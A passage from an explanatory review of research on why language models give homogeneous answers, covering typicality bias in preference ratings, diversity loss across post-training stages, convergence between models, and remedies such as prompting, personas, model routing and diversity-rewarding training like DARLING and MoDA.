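The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Putting the biased score into this formula gives a factor exp(α log P(y)/β), which equals P(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the P(y) already there gives

P_new(y) ∝ P(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers have the same quality factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on P(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of the most common answer.

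Suppose a base model gives three equally good metaphors for time probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting γ = 2 squares these to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives the new probabilities. The table shows these in per cent, alongside those for γ = 4.

| Metaphor | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50.0 | 65.8 | 86.6 |
| Weaver | 30.0 | 23.7 | 11.2 |
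| Thief | 20.0 | 10.5 | 2.2 |

The river metaphor becomes more likely even though nobody considers it better. The same reasoning could explain why different companies' models are similar, although Zhang and colleagues apply it to variety within one model. If two base models learned similar probabilities from the web, training on ratings from people with similar tastes would make the river more likely in both.

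The algebra is correct, but it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that preference training starts from the base model. Developers normally fine-tune the model on example answers first, which changes its probabilities. Raters' bias would still favour typical text, but the trained model's probabilities would no longer be a simple power of the base model's.

### How strong the bias is

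To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

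An answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for differences in correctness gave a slightly smaller α of 0.46 to 0.49.

This is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but some of the effect may reflect real quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable to a language model. The argument matters most for prompts that ask for metaphors or jokes, where correctness is a poor guide to whether two responses are equally good.

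In a simpler test on four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to human raters, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets and another mixed several sources. The test also did not adjust for correctness, so better answers may simply have been more likely.

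These estimates don't reveal how large γ is, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure β. There is also a mismatch of scale. The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, while the measurement used the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, γ would be

1 + 0.0057/0.1 ≈ 1.06

Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would instead give 6.7. For a ten-token slogan, the corrected figure is 1.57. Even an exponent of 1.06 can matter for long answers, because their total probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude. But the γ of 2 in the example is an illustration that the data neither confirm nor rule out.

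### When training removes variety

Suspicion fell on preference training early. Kirk and colleagues studied it in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training that uses a reward model. They found that it reduced variety both among answers to the same input and across different inputs, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

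Later studies attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages depending on the task. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that found diversity in story writing fell most steeply during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another study attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning.

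Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that preference training is only part of the cause. They had several versions of Tülu 3 70B, an open model, continue poems, and measured how similar the answers were using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The average similarity was about 0.55 for the base model, 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 0.89 after DPO. About 71% of the total rise therefore came before any preference training, and the familiarity argument doesn't explain that part. Some of the base model's variety was probably of little use, though, since a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may not do what the prompt asks.

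Karouzos and colleagues ran a broader test with Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. All 13 versions in the test had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model, but they followed three different routes:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is right.
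- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million further examples. These came from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models, and left out the reasoning. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths and stories, and measured variety as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

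| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during fine-tuning, and DPO removed little more. Training on broader examples restored some variety to Instruct, but DPO then removed much of it. The effect of DPO therefore depends on the training that precedes it, which may explain why earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages.

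Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of variety to having only two teachers, and advise developers to use more. This is plausible, because a model trained on a narrow set of answers learns to reproduce them. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning, and nobody has tested the effect of the number of teachers alone. Both training routes also ended with about a third of the original variety, so broader examples may delay the loss without preventing it.

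Other evidence also suggests that the choice of examples matters more than fine-tuning itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's answers. Depending on the model and the dataset, the answers can be more or less varied than the target, and fine-tuning can correct either problem.

Writing out the reasoning does not seem to cause the loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning first, its accuracy fell on hard tasks but its final answers became no more varied overall. Stories were a small exception, with average distance rising by 0.046.

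Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated variety on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. In a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. In maths, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety had been in wrong programs.

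This check isn't possible for stories, where the trade-off between variety and quality was sharp. The average distance between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for Think and Instruct, and the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept roughly all of the base model's variety but won only about half its comparisons. Its training included no reward for creative writing, so it may have kept its variety because training barely changed how it wrote stories.

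### When different models grow alike

These experiments measure variety within one model. Two models could each lose variety and still give different answers from each other, so the results do not by themselves explain similarity between models. Qiu and colleagues addressed this by comparing Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training.

The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell by almost a third with DPO, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The answers also grew more alike by sentence-level matching and by both measures of shared wording. This is the most direct evidence that preference training makes models more similar to each other, but it comes from a single pair. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so they may have more training data in common than models from rival companies.

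The two models' distinctive habits of form, such as stock openings and the use of headings, became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages made the models differ more in their headings, openings and closings, but less in how densely they used lists. A developer's example answers may therefore give a model much of its recognizable style, while preference training brings its content closer to that of other models.

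The effect of shared web text is harder to separate from these later causes. Base models do not reliably answer requests, so Qiu and colleagues had to show them three sample answers first. They treat the base models' scores only as a reference, because the samples could make the answers more or less alike. It is therefore still largely unknown how similar different companies' models are before post-training.

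### Whether newer models are more alike

If developers increasingly train on similar data with similar methods, newer models should resemble one another more than older ones did. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* tested this on 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each prompt in Infinity-Chat100 once and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects.

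The researchers divided the 27 months in which these models came out into nine consecutive periods of three release months each. They compared only models from different providers within each period, then fitted a straight line to the periods' average cosine distances. To stop providers with many models from dominating, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period.

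| Prompts | Distance in first period | Distance in last period | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Infinity-Chat100 | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

All 1,000 repetitions gave a downward slope for both sets of prompts, but the change on everyday prompts is very small. The fitted line falls by 0.013 over the eight steps from the first period to the last, with most of the decline from 2025 onwards. The fall in the test of unusual uses is about eight times as large, but that test has only ten prompts and treats a whole list of uses as one text. Its score could therefore reflect changes in how models lay out or explain their lists as well as changes in their ideas.

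The repetitions show that the trend does not depend on which model represents each provider. They do not account for other sources of uncertainty, such as the choice of prompts or the arrival of new providers in later periods. The study also could not control for shared training data or for models trained on each other's output, so it can't identify what caused the trend.

Qiu and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion with 15 open models, taking one release per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). They used the same 279 prompts as in their comparison of 18 models and again collected repeated answers from each model.

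Distances within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models mostly repeat themselves more. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. The next table shows some of the changes in between-model distance from 2024 to 2026, where a positive number means that models became less alike.

| Measure | Change in between-model distance (%) |
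|---|---|
| Embedding of whole answer | −10.0 |
| Sentence-level matching | +9.6 |
| Longest shared word sequence | +3.2 |
| Shared phrases | +1.2 |
| Use of lists | −39.8 |
| Length in characters | +31.5 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0 |
| Stock opening | +85.1 |
| Stock closing | +169.0 |

Both studies found that embedding distance between models fell, and this is the only kind of measure they share. They disagree because Qiu and colleagues also used other measures, many of which describe form. Their count of 14 out of 21 gives a stock closing remark the same weight as the meaning of the whole answer.

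The rise in sentence-level distance is more important because it concerns content, and this measure matched people's judgements of meaning more closely than embeddings did. It could mean that models increasingly cover the same subject but make different points about it. Differences in length may also contribute, because if one model writes much more than another, some of its sentences will have no close match even when the shorter answer contains nothing new.

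Greater repetition within each model can also reduce embedding distance between models, even if their typical answers do not move closer together. For a large number of answers, the average cosine between two models is

between = √(w₁ × w₂) × c

Here w₁ and w₂ are the average similarities within each model, and c is the cosine between the two models' average embeddings. If c stays at 0.90 while both models' within-model similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the similarity between the models rises from 0.72 to 0.81, only because each model's answers vary less. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* collected one answer from each model per prompt, so it can't separate this effect from convergence between the models' typical answers.

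The longer study also starts a year earlier and includes 33 closed models. Qiu and colleagues used only open models for their trend, with one per family per year, so a single unusual release could noticeably affect their averages. Because model sizes and designs changed between releases, Qiu and colleagues describe the trends without attributing them to any one factor.

### More varied factual claims

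*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models' answers were more varied in factual content. The study tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. It covered 155 topics with 200 prompts for each, such as a request for an essay on the topic, and collected 1.7 million answers.

A language model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. Software then grouped two claims if each implied the other, so different wordings of the same fact counted once. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims with the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used for ideas. A varied model's rarer claims take longer to turn up, so the researchers also reduced the samples until each covered about the same share of the claims its model was likely to make.

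Wright and colleagues found that models' claims became more varied over successive releases in every family except Qwen, for most model sizes. Qiu and colleagues found growing repetition, but they sent the same prompt repeatedly, whereas Wright and colleagues combined answers to 200 different prompts about a topic. Both results could hold if newer models answer each prompt more consistently but respond more to the differences between prompts. Newer models could also include more detail, which would add claims without making their stories or metaphors more varied. Wright and colleagues measured variety separately for each model, so their result does not show whether different models' claims have become less alike.

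Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and giving models web pages to consult generally increased variety. But every system's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 Google results for each topic. Those pages have many authors, so this is like comparing one model with several people. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a small set of standard ones. They measured variety but not how it changed over time, so newer models could still be more varied than older ones.

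## Ways to get more varied answers

A user who wants more variety can change the sampling settings, reword the prompt or consult several models. A developer can also train the model differently, but that takes far more effort, so it matters how well the easier methods work.

### Changing how the software draws tokens

Jiang and colleagues also tested min-p sampling at temperature 2. In that test, 81% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8, compared with about 92% and 79% in their main test. If both tests counted the same thing, this is a noticeable drop, but most of the repetition remained. The min-p test changed both the temperature and the cut-off rule, so it can't separate their effects.

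Schaeffer and colleagues object that the result is weak evidence about other methods, because nobody has shown that min-p increases variety. They rely on an earlier paper, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which reanalysed human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p. The original analysis left out a third of the scores and used flawed statistical tests. The reanalysis found no advantage for min-p over simpler sampling methods in quality, variety or the trade-off between them. The inventors later added a second human study with a different task and scoring guide, and the critics found no advantage there either.

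This does not prove that min-p has no effect. But the failure of one sampler of doubtful value is weak evidence against sampling methods in general and no evidence against prompting.

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, steer a model away from its usual answers more directly. Their software first collects 12 answers to a prompt and, for creative tasks, extracts phrases that recur in them. It then writes a new answer using a larger and a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Each possible next token gets the score

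new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

Tokens that are likely under both models therefore get lower scores. The user controls λ with a slider. The software subtracts a further 4 points from tokens in the recurring phrases. To keep the text readable, it also excludes tokens that are very unlikely under the larger model and limits repetition.

Khan and Wester report that this method raised semantic diversity by 85% to 167%, depending on the type of task. The safeguards were essential, because perplexity was about 54,000 without them and about 23 with them. In a study of 16 people who regularly use AI for creative work, 11 would have used the strongest setting for several kinds of task, while only three would have used ordinary output that widely. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

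The method needs the model's raw token scores, which users cannot see in most closed models. In some recent closed models, including the GPT-5 series, users cannot even set the temperature, according to *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026). Users of these models have to rely on the prompt to get more varied answers.

### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five variations on "Write a metaphor about time" and on the same request for their 11 other topics:

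- ask for a "creative" metaphor
- ask for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- suggest drawing on an unexpected domain, with bonus points for originality
- tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- tell it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else

They fixed the wordings in advance and otherwise repeated their earlier set-up, with the same 15 models.

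One of their measures, effective rank, estimates how many directions a set of embeddings spreads in. It uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas, but pᵢ is now the share of the total variance along direction i. With the poet prompt, the effective rank rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' pooled answers, and from 17.4 to 28.9 on average for a single model. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

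More directions in the embeddings do not necessarily mean more ideas, because unusual vocabulary can also spread the embeddings. When a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. However, the share of answers that the model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality, so those answers might be rich or muddled.

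The rewordings also did less to make the models' answers differ from one another. Measured by average distance, the models' typical answers did not move apart.

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, found a similar limit when they gave five models design problems using 25 prompts. Some prompts followed methods that help people get past obvious ideas, such as brainstorming. Others had the model sort its first ideas into categories and then look for ideas outside them. Simple prompting strategies could make solutions more original, but they remained similar across models. Given the same instruction to avoid obvious ideas, several models may settle on the same second choice.

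### Asking for several answers

When requests are independent, a model can't see its earlier answers and so has no way to avoid repeating them. One solution is to ask for several answers in a single reply, and another is to ask for them one at a time in the same conversation. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that both methods gave more variety than independent requests, at comparable quality.

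Verbalized sampling, from the paper of that name by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, also asks the model to state a probability for each answer. A user might request five metaphors about time with the probability of each. The paper's test with US states suggests that such a request can draw on more of the range of answers the model learned before post-training. The model writes the probabilities in its response, so the method also works with closed models.

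Hu and colleagues compared these methods on 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, with ten answers per prompt from each of four models. To measure variety, a language model split the answers into separate claims, and the researchers calculated the share of claims that did not overlap. An LLM judge rated quality, including factual accuracy and supporting evidence. After rescaling quality Q and diversity D to between 0 and 1 for each prompt, they combined them as

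score = 2QD / (Q + D)

This formula penalizes imbalance. A quality of 0.9 with a diversity of 0.1 gives a score of 0.18, while 0.5 for both gives 0.5. The table shows average scores, including those for two methods that search the web.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.417 | 0.346 |
| List in one reply | 0.267 | 0.236 | 0.160 | 0.518 |
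| One at a time, with earlier answers visible | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.450 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.364 | 0.410 | 0.273 | 0.586 |
| Ordinary web retrieval | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.319 | 0.329 |
| DIVERGE | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.713 |

Verbalized sampling produced clearly more varied answers than independent requests with Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1, made no real difference with GPT-OSS-120B, and produced less varied answers with GPT-5-mini. When Hu and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings of whole answers instead, verbalized sampling beat independent requests with all four models. They report that it increased variety but substantially reduced quality, especially in weaker models. Some of that loss may have occurred because they tested requests for information. Unlike metaphors, answers to these requests are judged partly on evidence, and a short item in a list has little room for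 it.

All these methods help a person who wants several options, but they do less to make answers differ from one person to another, because everyone may receive much the same list.

### Searching for other viewpoints

Letting a model consult web pages does not reliably make its answers more varied. In the table, ordinary retrieval scored below independent requests in every case, and Hu and colleagues found that it reduced diversity. Wright and colleagues found that web pages generally made models' claims more varied, but they combined answers to 200 different prompts on each topic. Someone who repeats a single question probably gets many of the same pages each time.

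DIVERGE organizes the search around viewpoints that earlier answers left out:

1. The model answers the question from web pages and summarizes the viewpoint it took.
2. It reviews its earlier answers and proposes a viewpoint they did not cover.
3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint. The software ranks the resulting pages by relevance and marks down those that resemble pages it has already used.
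4. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint and the selected pages, then revises it to fit the original question.
5. The process repeats from step 2 until there are enough answers.

DIVERGE roughly doubled diversity compared with independent requests, while quality fell by less than 2% on average. Its advantage is hard to judge from the combined scores alone, because the rescaling magnifies even a small gap in quality on a prompt. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of its low-quality answers and found that about 40% had partly strayed from what the user wanted and 30% gave overly generic recommendations. Each new answer requires a search and several model calls. The first answer is an ordinary one, so a person who asks only once gains nothing.

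### Giving the model different personas

Developers can prepare a set of personas, which are short descriptions of people, and have the model answer at least once with each, instead of finding new viewpoints for every question. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, argue that the personas need to differ from one another. They tested several ways of choosing five. One method picks them from an existing collection to maximize the distance in embedding space between the two closest personas. Another first has a language model rewrite existing personas to fill sparsely populated parts of the space, then selects five in the same way.

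Every task used the same personas, and Gemma 4 31B wrote all the answers. The table shows the results on Infinity-Chat. The similarity scores come from a different embedding model than the one Jiang and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Average similarity | Valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.946 | 95.0 |
| Five random personas | 0.864 | 100.0 |
| Five rewritten and selected personas | 0.798 | 99.2 |

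Random personas alone produced 0.082 of the total fall of 0.148, so more than half of the benefit required no special selection. Answers can also count as valid without being very useful. On the Alternative Uses Test, where an LLM judge rated how useful the ideas were, the rewritten personas lowered the average from 4.30 to 4.08. Combining them with a prompt that pushed for creativity made the ideas much more varied but lowered the average to 3.38.

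### Combining several models

Answers from different models are less alike than repeated answers from one model (average similarity of 0.750 compared with 0.857 in the multilingual study), so mixing models should add some variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety this adds, using 18 open models and prompts from NoveltyBench. They asked the models for as many valid answers as possible and collected 50 per prompt. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total, so 100% would require 50 distinct answers of top quality.

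| Models used | Prompts from WildChat (%) | Hand-picked prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 18.1 | 37.5 |
| Best single model overall | 23.8 | 47.0 |
| Best two models overall, half the answers each | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| Best model for each prompt, chosen in hindsight | 33.0 | 59.6 |

Pooling two models helped slightly on one set of prompts and hurt on the other. The second model brings new answers, but they replace half of the better model's answers, and some will be duplicates or of lower quality. The prompt also asked each model for a long list, so every model had already gone beyond its usual first answer. Pooling might help more when each model gives only one answer.

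Choosing the right model for each prompt helped much more, but nobody knows the right model in advance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small classifier that reads the prompt and predicts which model will do best. On 200 WildChat prompts not used in its training, the router scored 26.3%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. This 2.5-point gain is about a quarter of what choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight would give.

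The router's gain came from better answers. It produced fewer distinct answers than the best single model (38.1 out of 50, compared with 42.6), but their average quality was higher (3.5 compared with 2.9). Over the full set of WildChat prompts, the best single model was OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest of the 18 models. This fits the earlier finding that small models give very varied answers, but often worse ones.

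### Rewarding variety during training

Ordinary preference training rewards each answer only for its score, so it favours a few high-scoring answers. Developers can also reward an answer for differing from the model's other answers to the same prompt.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from each other. It multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that a classifier considers different from it. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its score. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full scores.

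The table compares DARLING with training on quality alone. The quality column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference model's.

| Model | Further training | Distinct answers out of 10 (NoveltyBench) | Quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 5.28 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 |
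| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | quality only | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 |

For the smaller model, DARLING mainly prevented the loss of variety that quality-only training caused. The larger model became clearly more varied than before. But DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as the one that scores NoveltyBench, so the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures.

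MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses embeddings to measure difference and has an explicit minimum for quality. Its training set has 10,000 prompts, about a fifth of them from Infinity-Chat. Training works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. The lowest, average and highest scores set a threshold for that prompt: τ = lowest + α × (highest − average).
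2. During training, the model answers the prompt six times. Each time, the system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, assigns a different number, such as "You are role 1".
3. The reward model gives each new answer a score s. The quality reward is μ × tanh((s − τ)/σ), where σ is proportional to the gap between the original model's average and lowest scores. The tanh function levels off, so an answer already far above the threshold gains little from scoring even higher.
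4. The diversity reward is d = (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity to the closest of the other five answers. An answer receives it only if s is at least τ.
5. The total reward is a weighted sum of the two, minus penalties for excessive length, the wrong language or faulty formatting.
6. The training algorithm compares each total with the average of the six. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely, while a further penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

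Suppose the original model's scores for a prompt have a minimum of 2, an average of 5 and a maximum of 7, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 2 + 0.5 × (7 − 5) = 3. The next table shows four invented answers.

| Answer | Quality score | Closest similarity | d | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Time is a stream | 5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Time is a thief | 5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
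| Off-topic text | 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |

The off-topic text differs most from the others, but it gets no credit for that because it falls below the threshold. The threshold is fairly lenient, since in this example an answer with a score of 3 would qualify even though the original model averaged 5.

The researchers then measured the average embedding distance between answers generated with role numbers in the system prompt, and compared it with the distance for the original models. For NoveltyBench, they also scored the answers' quality.

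| Original model | Distance, Infinity-Chat | Distance, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.132 → 0.482 | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 0.136 → 0.909 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.217 → 0.373 | 0.312 → 0.392 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.234 → 0.528 | 0.408 → 0.521 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

Variety rose in every case, but quality on NoveltyBench fell in two of the four. The paper also claims higher quality on Infinity-Chat, where it measures quality by accuracy on general tests such as maths and reading comprehension. That accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2% for Qwen3 8B without reasoning. This is good evidence that the training did not damage the model's general abilities, but it does not show that the open-ended answers were good.

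The distance of 0.909 is suspiciously high, because answers to the same prompt should normally have more in common than answers to different prompts. In the re-analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, answers to entirely different prompts had a typical cosine similarity of 0.11, which is a distance of 0.89. This comparison is rough because the embedding models differ.

A model can vary its answers and still fall into a pattern. In one example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original Qwen3 8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After MoDA training, the six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

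MoDA's answers had 77% more embedding diversity than the original model's when both were given the same role numbers, so the numbers alone do not explain the gains. Leaving the numbers out is meant to restore the model's standard behaviour, which suits questions with one correct answer. People who ask only once would therefore benefit only if the provider added role numbers to open-ended requests and varied them between users.

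### Whether the remedy must lie in training

In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampler's failure could not support this conclusion, and that the paper offered no evidence that training would work. Jiang and colleagues wanted to spare users from choosing settings, but Schaeffer and colleagues noted that a provider can rewrite prompts without involving users.

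The critics also argue that models can already produce alternatives and that a better prompt would bring them out. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors for time, and the rest contained many rarer comparisons. But much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors at once. Among the 617 answers in the critics' own data that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model has the same range of alternatives.

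Jiang and colleagues have since softened their position. They now call decoding and similar methods an important part of the solution and training "another crucial component", because training can preserve variety by default. The revised claim is much easier to defend, since DARLING shows that training can preserve or increase the number of distinct answers without lowering measured quality, and prompts and personas can add variety without retraining. Neither approach has been shown to be enough to solve the problem of similarity between companies' models. The two training studies measured variety only within each model, and the prompting studies that compared models found that much of the similarity remained.

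## How well model scores match human ratings when people disagree

Preference training and methods that reward variety along with quality both depend on a model that scores answers. If its scores are wrong for answers that people disagree about, training passes those errors on to the language model. Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of scorer with 31,250 human judgements and concluded that scores match average human ratings less well when answers are about equally good, and when raters disagree about an answer.

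The correlations behind this conclusion mostly fall. But a correlation can fall either because the scorer makes larger errors or because the answers differ less in quality, which leaves less for any scorer to detect. Only larger errors would mean the scorer is worse at judging these answers.

### The ratings

Jiang and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 prompts in Infinity-Chat100 at random. For each prompt, they pooled the answers from all their models, sorted them into 15 clusters and took one answer from each cluster, so that raters would not see the same idea over and over. Twenty-five people then rated each answer from 1 to 5:

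50 prompts × 15 answers × 25 people = 18,750 ratings

A 1 meant that the answer failed entirely to meet the user's needs, and a 5 that it fully met or exceeded expectations. Another 25 people per item compared pairs of answers to the same prompt:

50 prompts × 10 pairs × 25 people = 12,500 preferences

Raters could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say that the two were similar. One prompt asked for a Google ad for mobile car cleaning, with two sentences of at most 30 characters each. One answer was lively, but its sentences were 73 and 60 characters long. The other was plainer, with sentences of 39 and 33 characters. Both broke the limit, but the second came closer, so a rater who cares about the limit might prefer it, while one who cares about the sales pitch might prefer the first.

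The 2,296 raters came from Prolific and spoke English as their first language. About 44% were American, 29% British and 13% Canadian. Each session covered 15 single answers or 20 pairs, so 1,875 sessions would have been enough for all the ratings. That is fewer than the number of raters, so most people probably completed only one session. With so few ratings per person, it is hard to tell differences in taste from differences in strictness. A strict rater may give a 2 where a lenient one gives a 4, even if both would rank the answers in the same order. The pairs largely avoid this problem because each rater compares two answers directly.

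### Measuring disagreement

For single answers, Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of raters who chose rating i. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same rating. With five possible ratings, it reaches its maximum of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits when each rating gets a fifth of the votes.

Suppose 2 people give an answer a 1, 5 give it a 2, 8 give it a 3, 7 give it a 4 and 3 give it a 5. The shares are 0.08, 0.20, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.12, and the entropy is

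0.29 + 0.46 + 0.53 + 0.51 + 0.37 ≈ 2.16 bits

This is close to the maximum, although 20 of the 25 people chose one of the three middle ratings. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between ratings. The next table compares this answer with two other invented ones, including one that people either love or hate.

| Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | Average | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
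| 2, 5, 8, 7, 3 | 3.16 | 1.25 | 2.16 |
| 12, 0, 1, 0, 12 | 3.00 | 3.84 | 1.20 |
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 14 | 4.40 | 0.64 | 1.47 |

The answer that splits people into two camps has by far the highest variance but the lowest entropy. Selecting by entropy therefore favours answers whose ratings are spread across the whole scale, and may miss the ones that divide people most sharply.

The answers with the highest entropy must also have averages near the middle of the scale. Ratings spread evenly over the scale average exactly 3, and an answer with an average of 4 can have an entropy of at most about 1.94 bits.

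For pairs, Jiang and colleagues used a different formula:

disagreement = 1 − (max(C₁, C₂) + 0.5 × C_tie) / C_total

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of people who preferred each answer, and C_tie is the number who found them similar. If 12 people prefer the first answer, 8 prefer the second and 5 prefer neither, the result is

1 − (12 + 2.5) / 25 = 0.42

The formula can be rearranged as

disagreement = 0.5 − |C₁ − C₂| / (2 × C_total)

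In this form, the disagreement score depends only on the gap between the number of votes for each answer. A 12–12 split with one vote for "similar" scores 0.5, the maximum. But 25 votes for "similar" also score 0.5, even though all 25 people agree. The "high disagreement" pairs therefore include some where people agree the two answers are about equally good.

### The scorers and the subsets

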